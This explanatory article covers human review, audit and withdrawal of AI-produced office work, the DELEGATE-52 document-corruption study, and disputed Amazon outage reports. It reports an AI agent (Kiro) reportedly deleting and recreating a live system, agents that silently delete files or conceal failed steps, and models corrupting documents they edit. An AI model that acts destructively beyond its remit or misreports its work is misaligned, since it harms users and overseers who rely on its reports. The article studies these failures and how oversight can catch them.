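# Human oversight of AI-automated office work: how organisations review, audit and remove what AI produces

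## What overseeing AI-produced work involves

Human oversight of AI-automated office work is the practice of checking, approving and, where necessary, withdrawing the documents, programs and records that AI systems produce inside organisations. It grew out of older routines such as the manager's signature, the second reader on a contract and the yearly audit. Those routines relied on the rarely stated assumption that a document takes longer to write than to read. For much office work, AI systems now write documents faster than people can read them, and the employee who passes a draft on may not have read it.

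Figures for the scale of the change come mostly from the companies concerned. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, estimated in September 2026 that up to half of pull requests start in chats with an AI agent. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reads before it takes effect. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) covers another company, where fewer than one employee in six answered a survey. Only 12 of the 412 respondents used none of the AI tools that the company pays for, about the same share as in the rest of its workforce. Neither figure covers how much of the AI output anybody checked.

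### One report, three activities

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as file editors or databases, with limited human input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, explains that using an agent differs from prompting a language model once because the agent works in a loop. It plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. The software around the model turns its text into actions. An organisation can also build approval gates into that software, where the work stops until a named person agrees.

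Agents produce artefacts, which are lasting products of work that others will rely on, such as reports, programs, spreadsheets, court orders or encyclopedia articles. A chatbot's reply becomes an artefact only when somebody keeps it, for example by pasting it into a client's file.

Review is a person's check of one artefact before it is used or released. For example, an AI agent might query a firm's purchasing database, write a fifteen-page quarterly report on supplier spending, with tables, and recommend dropping one supplier. An analyst then reviews the report before it goes to the purchasing committee. She can catch a column that does not add up, a supplier that closed two years ago, or a recommendation that ignores a contract still in force. She would have trouble catching an error that leaves the whole report consistent. If the agent's query counted refunds as purchases, every total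 would be too high, but the totals would still agree with each other.

An audit takes place after the review, and the auditor is someone who neither wrote nor reviewed the report. She checks a sample of artefacts or the review process itself. Suppose that three months later she draws 20 of the quarter's 300 agent-written reports and recalculates their figures from the invoices. If the refund error affects a tenth of the reports, her sample has about a 90% chance of including it, but an error in a single report has only a one-in-fifteen chance of being included. She can also check the review log. If the analyst approved fifteen pages ninety seconds after opening them, that is a finding even if the pages contain no errors. By then the committee has already dropped the supplier, so the audit comes too late to inform that decision.

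Removal means taking an artefact out of use by reverting, withdrawing, replacing or erasing it. The artefact's owner or whoever keeps the firm's records does this, but only after someone has found a fault. Removal is difficult because the fault may have spread to other documents. If a report contained inflated totals, for example, a committee's minutes may already quote them and next year's budget may have copied them. Provenance records make the affected documents quicker to find, because they list who or what produced each artefact, with which system, from which sources and with whose approval.

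### Approving each output, or watching the process

The analyst in the example approves each output before it goes out. Another firm might let the agent send reports as it finishes them and have someone watch the process, with the power to stop it. People often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", though they use the terms loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply "human in the loop" to any set-up in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They find that the phrase combines several older ideas: the pilot who prevents harm, the officer who authorises a weapon, and the worker whose corrections train a model.

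*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction based on timing. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight examines many outputs together over days or weeks and leads to changes in the AI system, the task or the organisation. The analyst does real-time oversight, and the auditor's work is close to systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues propose their framework for high-risk uses such as medicine, and it still needs testing. But one of its conditions, that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough control to act on it, applies to any office.

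The approver and the supervisor miss different things. The approver sees every finished output but little of how it was produced. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, argues that this is a serious gap with agents, which may silently edit or delete files, call the right tool with the wrong settings, or produce reports that conceal a failed step. In the purchasing example, the mistake is in the database query, which does not appear in the fifteen pages. The supervisor could in principle see the query, but agents generate intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully read them. In practice, the supervisor depends on logs, thresholds and alarms that somebody chose in advance. The paper argues from other researchers' findings. It makes a good case that checking outputs is insufficient, but it does not establish how often an office reviewer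 would miss a mistake like the one in the query.

### When output exceeds reading time

If a careful read of one document takes 12 minutes, a reviewer working eight hours without meetings or breaks can read 40 documents a day. One reviewer is then just enough if the firm's agents produce 40 documents a day. If they produce 120, the firm needs three reviewers to read them all with the same care.

If the reviewer keeps to 12 minutes per document, the queue grows by 80 documents a day. After a five-day week, 400 are waiting, which is ten working days of reading, so the next one to arrive will wait two weeks. If the firm cannot wait that long, she can spread her 480 minutes a day over all 120 documents, at 4 minutes each, or read 40 properly and let the other 80 go out unread.

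The price of each choice depends on how often the documents are wrong and how well she reads at speed. For illustration, assume that one document in ten contains a serious error, that a 12-minute read catches three such errors in four, and that a 4-minute read catches one in four. A day's work then looks like this:

| What the reviewer does | Documents read | Errors caught | Faulty documents released | Added to the queue |
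|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads for 12 minutes each; the rest wait | 40 | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| Reads all of them for 4 minutes each | 120 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Reads 40 for 12 minutes each; the rest go out unread | 40 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

On these assumptions, nine faulty documents get through whether the reviewer skims everything or reads a third of it in full. A day of skimming leaves 120 approvals in the log, whereas a day of partial reading leaves 40, and the firm knows that nobody has looked at the other 80 documents. Skimming lets fewer faulty documents through only if a 4-minute read catches more than one in four of them, which may be true of invoices but seems less likely for legal drafts. To have every document read in full by the deadline, the firm needs two more reviewers or fewer documents.

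Oversight saturation occurs when AI systems produce more than their reviewers can examine, so that review becomes nominal. Reid and colleagues mention oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene as one of the failures that link groups of interacting agents to wider concerns in AI safety. In the office example, saturation doesn't require a group of interacting agents. It begins at the forty-first document, and the approval log will not show the change.

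### Automation bias and the person who takes the blame

More reviewers would solve saturation but not automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Even reviewers with plenty of time can show this bias. Mitchell and colleagues collect findings that people accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong, and agree with an AI system's answer more readily if they see it before forming their own. Readers take fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code which passes its tests is correct. According to *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it.

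People who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, a condition known as approval fatigue. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower effect as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues make the strong claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence is partly preliminary, self-reported or drawn from other fields, so the size of the effect in office work is still unknown, though field studies of code review have begun to provide measurements.

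The remedies conflict with each other. An analyst who writes down her own rough estimate of supplier spending before opening the agent's report has some protection against being swayed by its numbers, but this takes five minutes that her schedule doesn't include. Staff rotation and deliberate pauses, both of which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, also take time, so a firm that allows reviewers only enough time to skim has in effect decided against these measures.

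When review fails under these conditions, the reviewer's name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system and its designers. The reviewer with 120 documents a day closely fits this description. If one of the nine faulty documents costs a client money, the log will record that she approved it, but probably not that she had four minutes to review it. Gaube and colleagues warn similarly of structures that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

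A named reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a document if they had the time and information to judge it and the authority to refuse it, because they were then in control of the result. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues ask for oversight to be explicitly assigned, with training and a defined place in the organisation. In Europe, the AI Act also makes oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty. Often the person with the most control over a bad document is the colleague who sent it on without reading it.

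### Workslop

Researchers at BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab call what that colleague produced "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received some in the past month, 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time, and recipients lost an average of 1 hour 56 minutes per incident. For the reviewer in the capacity example, an incident of that length would take as long as nearly ten careful reads.

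BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee and at $9 million a year for a firm of 10,000. If 4,000 of those employees are affected, $186 a month each comes to $8.9 million a year. With the 41% prevalence that ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives for the estimate, the total is just under $9.2 million. Some summaries, including BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, give the $186 as a cost "per employee", without the word "affected". The researchers cannot have meant that, because the total would then exceed $22 million.

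The estimate is much weaker than its precision suggests. It rests entirely on self-reports, including respondents' judgement that AI had produced the work. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, quotes the survey question, which asked about content that respondents "believe is AI-generated" and found unhelpful or low in quality. He objects that the survey had no comparison with what the same colleagues would have sent without AI, and that it counted bad AI work but not good. The missing comparison matters because people also wrote poor memos before 2022, and others spent time repairing them.

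A figure from Alex Liebscher, BetterUp's senior research scientist, supports the first objection. He told the journalist Katie Jacobs, for *Stop the workslop*, that the nearly two hours were only about 20 minutes more than it would have taken if the sender had not used AI. If only those 20 minutes are attributed to AI, the $9 million falls to roughly $1.5 million. That may be too low, since it assumes that colleagues would have sent just as many poor documents without AI, which makes them very easy to produce. BetterUp calls its estimate a minimum because it leaves out staff turnover and lost trust. But BetterUp also sells coaching and a "Human Transformation Platform" as the remedy, so an independent estimate would be preferable. A fairer questionnaire would ask about gains as well as losses, as the survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* did. Employees stated how many hours an AI tool had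 saved or lost them that week, and separately how much time they had lost to colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated.

There is also no good evidence that the problem is growing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*, reported a rise in clean-up time from two hours to 3.4. But the two hours are BetterUp's figure for one incident, rounded from 1 hour 56 minutes, while the 3.4 hours are a monthly average from the research team's preprint, *Workslop*, which has 962 respondents. BetterUp's publication and the preprint may even share data. In the preprint, 52.7% of workers admitted to sending workslop, which rounds to BetterUp's 53%. BetterUp's cost estimate of $186 also fits the preprint's 3.4 hours better than its own 1 hour 56 minutes, because it works out at about $55 an hour, a believable labour cost, rather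 than $96.

The survey is more persuasive on how workslop affects relations between colleagues. Of those who had received it, 42% thought the sender less trustworthy and 32% did not want to work with that person again. Niederhoffer, one of the researchers, told HR Brew (2026) that executives had focused on lost productivity, but that the mistrust would do more lasting damage. Rank also affects whether people send poor work back. *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, 'workslop' is a giant time suck* (MacLellan, 2025) quotes a project manager who received poor work from her supervisor, felt unable to return it, and redid it herself. No review log records this kind of repair, and the supervisor learns nothing from it.

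Lütke complained of the same behaviour on a podcast on 15 September 2026. He spoke of "slop grenades that people toss at each other", by which he meant emails and code that the sender has barely read and colleagues must then review. This is one executive's impression, but it carries some weight because he had pressed his own staff to use AI. In 2025 he had told Shopify's staff that using it was "a baseline expectation" and that teams should show why AI could not do a job before asking for more resources. Osmonbekov also cites Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-teaching company Duolingo, who said that of 1,000 AI-written stories about 20% might be "pure slop". Somebody would have to read all 1,000 to find those 200, which would take 25 working days at 12 minutes a story.

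### Four ways to take an artefact back

Some faulty work will get through any of these arrangements. Gaube and colleagues list interventions that include correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision and retraining the system. Most of these protect future outputs, so a faulty report already on file has to be dealt with separately. An organisation has four options for doing this.

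An organisation can revert to an earlier version known to work, which programmers call a rollback. Reverting is fast, and nobody has to understand the fault first. It suits programs and shared documents with a version history. But it also discards every good change made since that version, and it doesn't help with a report that an agent wrote from scratch, because no sound earlier version exists.

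The organisation can correct the report and reissue it. Someone reruns the purchasing query without the refunds, replaces the tables, and sends out a new version with a date and a list of changes. The danger is that they fix only the error a reader reported. If nobody properly read the original, the corrected version also needs a full review, which takes at least 12 minutes. Old copies will also remain in people's inboxes, where they look as official as the new one.

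Withdrawing an artefact with a notice keeps it on record while warning readers to stop relying on it and explaining why. This is the better course when the artefact has too many faults to repair or when people have already acted on its contents. The purchasing committee needs to learn that its grounds for dropping the supplier were wrong, and it would not learn this from a silent replacement.

Erasing deletes the artefact and any copies that can be found. It may be necessary when the file contains personal or confidential data that should never have been included. In other cases it has serious drawbacks, because auditors can no longer examine the artefact and people who relied on it can no longer check what they read in it. Copies often survive in backups and forwarded emails. A firm that erases an artefact can still keep its provenance record, with the sensitive content removed, so that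 the event remains on file.

The purchasing report probably needs a withdrawal notice on the day somebody finds the error, then a corrected version once the query is fixed. The budget that copied the old totals needs its own correction.

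## Errors that AI introduces when it edits documents: the DELEGATE-52 experiment

The purchasing report in the earlier example was wrong before anyone opened it. An AI system can also introduce errors into a document that was correct before the system edited it. For example, a treasurer might ask for a ledger to be sorted by date and get it back correctly sorted but with three amounts changed. She has little reason to check the amounts because she asked only for sorting.

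Microsoft researchers measured this kind of damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026). They had 19 language models repeatedly edit real documents and compared the results with the originals. After 20 interactions, the three strongest models had lost or altered 25% of the content on average. The average for all 19 models was about 50%.

### How an edit and its reverse measure damage

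The DELEGATE-52 test covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, program code, recipes, crystal structures and sheet music. It has 310 work environments of about 15,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Each environment contains a document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens for the model to edit, a handful of editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the tasks do not need. The unneeded files are included because in an office the right file is usually stored among others.

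One of the documents is a ledger from the non-profit Hack Club. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* calls Hack Club fictional, but the test's rules exclude invented material.

Suppose that a treasurer wants this ledger split into one file for each expense category. To grade the result in the usual way, an accountant would have to prepare the correct set of files, and somebody would have to do the same for each of the benchmark's 2,125 editing tasks. Laban and colleagues avoid this by asking the model to undo its own work:

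1. The model receives the original ledger, *s*, with an instruction to split it by category. It produces a set of files, *t*.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives *t* with an instruction to merge the files into one ledger. It produces a reconstructed ledger, *ŝ*.
3. A program compares *s* with *ŝ* and gives a score between 0 and 1.

A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers already have the right answer. Where an edit would destroy information, such as the order of the entries, they instruct the model to record that information in a separate file. The next round trip starts from *ŝ* and uses a different edit. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

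The comparison has to detect a changed amount but ignore harmless differences, such as extra spaces. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate program for each kind of document. Each program splits the document into parts, such as the entries of a ledger or the ingredients of a recipe, and compares those. They tested each program by deleting parts. If *K* of *N* parts are missing, the score must not exceed 1 − *K*/*N*, so a ledger that has lost 20 of its 200 entries can score at most 0.9.

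A model could score well without doing the work by returning the ledger unedited both times. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 single steps, and in 93.8% of them the model had attempted all or part of the instruction. In 16.7% it had attempted only part, which is easier to reverse, so the published scores probably overstate the models' performance slightly. Because each score covers the edit and its reversal together, it also doesn't show which of the two caused the damage, or whether the split files would have satisfied the treasurer.

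### A ledger over four round trips

In a hypothetical example of the scoring, a model edits a ledger of 200 entries. On the first round trip, it splits the ledger by category and merges it again. All 200 entries return intact, so the score is 1.00. On the second round trip, it sorts the entries by date and restores the original order, again without a mistake.

On the third trip, the model groups the entries by project, and when it puts them back, ten are missing and others have the wrong amount or account. Suppose the score falls to 0.80. Laban and colleagues divide such a loss into deletion and corruption by counting the entries that remain. Here 190 of 200 remain, a coverage of 0.95. Deletion is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and corruption is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. Entries that are present but wrong therefore account for three-quarters of the loss.

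On the fourth trip the model makes no new mistakes, but it copies the wrong amounts from earlier trips, so the score stays at 0.80. The treasurer now has a tidy ledger of 190 entries, most of them correct.

### How much the models lost, and when

The 19 models lost an average of 18% of a document's content after two interactions and a third after six, according to IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on*. GPT 5.4, one of the three strongest, kept 94.3% of the content after two interactions and 71.5% after 20. GPT 4o, from November 2024, kept 14.7% after 20. In a longer test of a few models, GPT 5.4 had fallen below 60% by 100 interactions and was still declining, though more slowly.

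Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points out of 100, and their analysis of single runs shows that such failures account for more than 80% of the damage in every model. The averages above suggest a more gradual decline. Business Today's *As companies lean on AI, a Microsoft study flags a growing risk* (2026) also described the damage as gradual, with simple mistakes piling up over repeated editing.

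| Model | Runs with a critical failure after 2 interactions | Runs with a critical failure after 20 interactions | Share of damage from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 4.1 | 25.3% | 79.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT 4o | 77.2% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 19.2 points per run to critical failures. Only 38.1% of its runs had one, so those runs must have lost about 50 points each on average, while the other 62% lost little. This suggests that most of the best model's files were nearly intact and more than a third were badly damaged. A manager who reads "25% corrupted" may instead picture every file as a quarter wrong. IT Brew confused the share of content corrupted with the frequency of failure when it reported that top models corrupted data "about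 one-quarter of the time".

This pattern makes a short trial misleading. A team that tests Gemini 3.1 Pro on one edit and its reverse has a more than 90% chance of seeing no critical failure, and might reasonably stop checking.

The stronger models' errors are also harder to notice. Deletion made up 70–73% of the damage for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, and it is easier to notice because a ledger that has lost half its entries looks short. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, deletion made up only 22–27%. The rest was corruption, meaning content that was still in the document but had the wrong value, wording or position. Laban and colleagues could measure this split for only 38 of the 52 kinds of document, but when they separately tagged individual failures, they also found more corruption than deletion.

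### Which documents and tasks suffer most

Python code had less than 1% damage on average after 20 interactions, and Laban and colleagues consider current models ready for delegated work of that kind. Other documents were damaged more. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, the average score was 97.3% for science and engineering files, 91.5% for structured records and 89.9% for everyday documents. Repetitive, numerical files tend to be damaged less than prose, although the differences are statistically small. A model's success with code is therefore weak evidence of how well it will edit a policy document.

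Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting or merging, were harder than local changes. Scores fell from 94.0% on tasks with one kind of operation to 82.6% on tasks that combined five.

Document length made a larger difference. The researchers cut five documents, including a ledger, to several sizes and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits at each size. After 20 interactions, it had preserved 91.4% of the content in the 1,000-token versions and 59.9% in the 10,000-token versions, which were about as long as the fifteen-page purchasing report. Irrelevant files also lowered GPT 5.4's final score on the main test, from 77.8% to 71.5%.

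Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python, and all four did worse than they had without the tools. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%. A short program can sort a ledger without retyping any amounts, but the models often rewrote files by hand even when they could have used code. Mihai Criveti, chief architect of IBM's agent software, told IBM that many models begin to perform poorly at around 10,000 tokens, whatever their nominal limit. That fits the results on document length, but how a well-built commercial agent would perform remains an open question.

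### Microsoft's clarification

Microsoft Research addressed that last point on 15 May 2026, after the paper had drawn wide attention. Its *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) withdraws none of the results. It gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions and describes the benchmark as a stress test of work that people delegate with little checking between steps. The word "corruption" refers to changes in a document's meaning. The researchers did not measure whether the model completed the task or a user would be satisfied.

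The post also stresses that the tool experiment used a simplified set-up, which does not represent commercial systems built for particular kinds of work. Microsoft Research adds that such systems can reduce the damage through verification loops, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, since a verification loop can catch a wrong total before the file reaches anybody. But the post doesn't measure how much damage these systems prevent, and Microsoft sells AI products to offices. A buyer could fairly ask a supplier to run the same test on its product and share the results.

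In the paper, Laban and colleagues call current models "unreliable delegates" and advise users to monitor them closely. The post warns against concluding that AI systems lack practical value. These positions differ mainly in tone, and both can be right, because a system that needs checking may still save time, depending on how long the checking takes.

### Round trips and real office work

The forward edits, such as splitting a ledger, are ordinary requests that an auditor or a treasurer might make, but the reverse edits exist mostly for measurement. A treasurer who wants the single ledger back opens the saved copy, so half of the 20 interactions have no close equivalent in her work. Hardly any office splits a ledger and merges it again ten times, so the loss after two interactions is a better guide to a day's editing than the loss after 20.

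In other respects the test is easier than office work. The documents are short, and every instruction has one correct result. The test omits requests such as "tighten the summary" because nobody can specify their reverse. Its edits are also designed to be independent of each other, whereas in a real report one edit often builds on another, including any mistakes in it. *LEDGER* (2026), a study of AI document editing, includes sequences of three to five dependent edits, such as revising a section, adding evidence after it, and then strengthening its links to the results.

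GPT 5.4 also lost more content when the edits varied. It kept about 87% when the researchers repeated a single edit and its reverse for ten round trips, but 67% when they alternated between different edits. The lower figure is probably more relevant to office work, where files go through many different edits.

The 25% figure therefore does not estimate the damage in an average company file. There is better evidence that the damage comes from rare, large failures that leave the document looking normal. This should concern any organisation whose staff pass on AI output unread, whatever the exact rate.

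The rate has probably changed since the experiment. The newest model tested dates from March 2026, and no DELEGATE-52 scores seem to be public for models released since. Scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, which suggests that later models would do better. Other tests from 2026 indicate that AI still makes errors when it edits documents, though their scores are not comparable with those from DELEGATE-52. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on edits to Word files and found that even the strongest scored lower on combined edits than on single ones. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tested whether edits to office files preserve the rest of the file. One system scored 90 out of 100 on several easy tasks but still failed the strict check.

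### Checks that expose the damage

Reading through the edited ledger is a poor way to find a changed amount, because a wrong amount looks like a correct one. A computer can find most such changes in seconds by comparing the ledger with the version from before the edit, but only if someone has kept that version.

**An untouched original** belongs where the agent has no permission to write, since agents sometimes delete files as well as alter them. The copy makes the other checks possible and gives the treasurer a version to return to, but it doesn't detect errors by itself. Comparing the edited document with it also won't reveal mistakes that were already in the first draft, such as an inflated total or a fabricated citation, because they will appear in both versions.

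Saving a copy of the document after every edit helps reviewers find the edit that introduced an error. Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, told IT Brew that agents should write a plain-text record of their output at each stage. This is useful as long as the record contains the output itself, because an agent's description of what it did may leave out the change that caused the error.

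**Comparing versions line by line.** A program can list every line that differs between two files. If the treasurer asked for one payee's name to be corrected, the list should contain one line, and 40 lines would be a reason to stop. Sorting a file moves nearly every line, so three changed amounts are hard to spot among 200 reported differences. She can avoid this by sorting both versions by entry number before comparing them. Rewritten prose can't be sorted this way, so somebody has to read it against the old text.

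A reviewer should compare the latest version with the original as well as with the one before it. If she overlooks a wrong amount after the third edit, comparing the third and fourth versions won't reveal it. Comparing only the visible text of a spreadsheet also misses errors. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on complex office files, lists formulas, validation rules and bookmarks among the things that agents break while completing an edit. If an agent replaces a formula with its current result, the sheet looks the same, but the result won't update when next month's figures go in.

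Reconciling totals can catch some errors, because an edit that only rearranges a ledger should leave the number of entries, the grand total and each category's subtotal unchanged. In the invented ledger, the ten missing entries would lower the count. Moving a payment from travel to catering would change only the subtotals. None of these figures would change if two travel payments swapped amounts, or if an entry had the wrong date or payee. Reviewers also need to recalculate the totals from the edited entries, because a model that rewrites a ledger may copy the old total.

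When the instruction concerns only section 4 of a report, a program can check that every character of the other sections is unchanged. Greene suggested a word count for documents that nobody expects to change. An exact comparison is just as easy and much stricter, and it catches altered figures that leave the word count the same. Neither check covers section 4 itself, where the model was allowed to make changes. The exact comparison will also pass a section that should have changed but didn't, such as a summary on page one that still reports the old spending after a table in section 4 has been corrected to show less.

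Laban and colleagues tested whether a second AI system, GPT 5.4, could judge if the two versions meant the same. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with those of the specialised programs, but only 0.47 when the two versions were of similar length, which is when a reviewer most needs help. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked similar on the surface, while simple measures of text similarity scored harmless rewording too low. Having agents check their own files does not solve the problem either. *DocOps* describes a clear gap between a general review of the output and the precise checks that a document requires.

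The software engineer Julien Danjou, discussing the experiment in *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, points out that programmers had the same problem with human colleagues and responded by adding automatic checks on every change to the code. Ledgers, price lists and calendars could have similar checks, because they follow explicit rules that a program can test. The experiment's 52 comparison programs show that such checks are feasible, though each took separate work to build and test. For a contract or a policy paper, a program can identify the sentences that changed, but a person still has to judge whether their meaning has changed.

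## Senior approval for AI-assisted changes: the disputed case of Amazon

When a check needs human judgement, an organisation has to decide whose judgement it needs and which changes must wait for it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after a run of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any change they made with the help of AI. Amazon says it introduced no such rule. The public evidence consists of leaked documents, accounts from unnamed employees and Amazon's short statements, and these conflict on several points.

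### The December outage

Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. Four people told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and the system was down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, adds that AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that these engineers could make changes without the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

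The Financial Times published its report late on 19 February 2026, according to TechTarget, and Amazon replied the next day. Amazon confirms the interruption but disputes its importance and cause. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and argues that the same fault could occur with any tool or with manual work. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless a user changes that setting.

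Amazon has confirmed the interruption, the service involved and the misconfigured role. The 13-hour duration and the deletion come from unnamed sources. In its statement, Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and didn't mention the deletion.

The two explanations are largely compatible. An agent with an engineer's permissions can delete whatever the engineer can delete, so the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent, if the sources are right, carried it out. Amazon is correct that a person could have done the same by hand, but that doesn't show that a person would have chosen to delete a live environment to repair it. Amazon has also said that it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, an extract from The Register's coverage, notes that the company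 has released no data that would let anyone else check.

The newspaper reported a second outage, involving another of Amazon's AI assistants, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

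After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The rule is consistent with a mistake by either a user or an AI agent, because a second reviewer can catch both, though The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation of user error. Amazon has publicly confirmed adding this approval requirement, whether or not the March report of another is accurate.

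### The March outages and the reported sign-off rule

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's retail site failed for about six hours, and shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Amazon attributed the failure at the time to "a software code deployment". The outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the site in a week.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, wrote to staff that its availability "has not been good recently". He planned to use the weekly operations meeting on 10 March to examine why. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for that meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure had widespread effects. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. According to *Amazon puts humans further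 back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a mistaken one.

Press accounts differ on whether the sign-off rule was already in force. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents it as an existing requirement, while Rogelberg describes it as one of several guardrails that Treadwell reportedly intended to introduce through the meeting.

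Amazon denies most of this. It says that the meeting was routine and that the outages it covered were unrelated. According to the company, only one outage involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and none involved AI-written code. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false, and it told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It also says that the Financial Times has corrected some of its original claims.

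The two accounts can both be partly true. The briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon counted the outages of about a week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written". If an engineer types a command that an AI tool recommended, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. The wiki incident seems to have been of this kind.

Amazon's further claim that the wiki incident's cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. Amazon argues that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. This explains the size of the outage, but the mistake began with an AI tool's bad advice. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocks the distinction between an AI tool that writes bad code and one that misinforms the person writing it. Amazon's statement also does not identify which outage this was. Roytburg's headline links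 the advice to the retail site's crash, but the six-hour failure may have been a different incident.

Other leaked documents concern a "code safety reset". NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that for 90 days engineers would need two reviews, and would have to document their changes, before altering any of 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, the aim was to add "controlled friction" to these changes. Such a rule covers every change to the listed systems, including handwritten code. Amazon could therefore have asked for more review while truthfully denying a special rule for engineers who use AI. It is also possible that managers proposed the sign-off and then dropped it. Since the evidence for the sign-off rule comes from leaks and Amazon has explicitly denied the rule, it is safest to treat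 it as a reported plan.

Amazon's later published changes deal with incentives. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Some employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which Amazon closed in May 2026. On 27 October the company published revised guidelines for software engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in them the company calls measures such as lines of code "deeply flawed" and asks engineers to explain where AI does not help. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes the same shift towards results for customers. These changes may reduce the needless code that reviewers receive, but they don't settle who must approve a change. No public account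 seems to explain what happened to the reset after its 90 days.

### How an approval gate works

An approval gate needs criteria for which changes have to wait. The reported Amazon rule had two, the use of AI and the engineer's rank, and both have weaknesses. Reviewers can't tell from finished code whether AI helped to write it, so the gate depends on a record kept by the tool or on the engineer's honesty, and an engineer who admits to using AI has to wait longer. Rank is easier to establish, but a senior engineer can also give an agent too much access, and the rule would let that change through.

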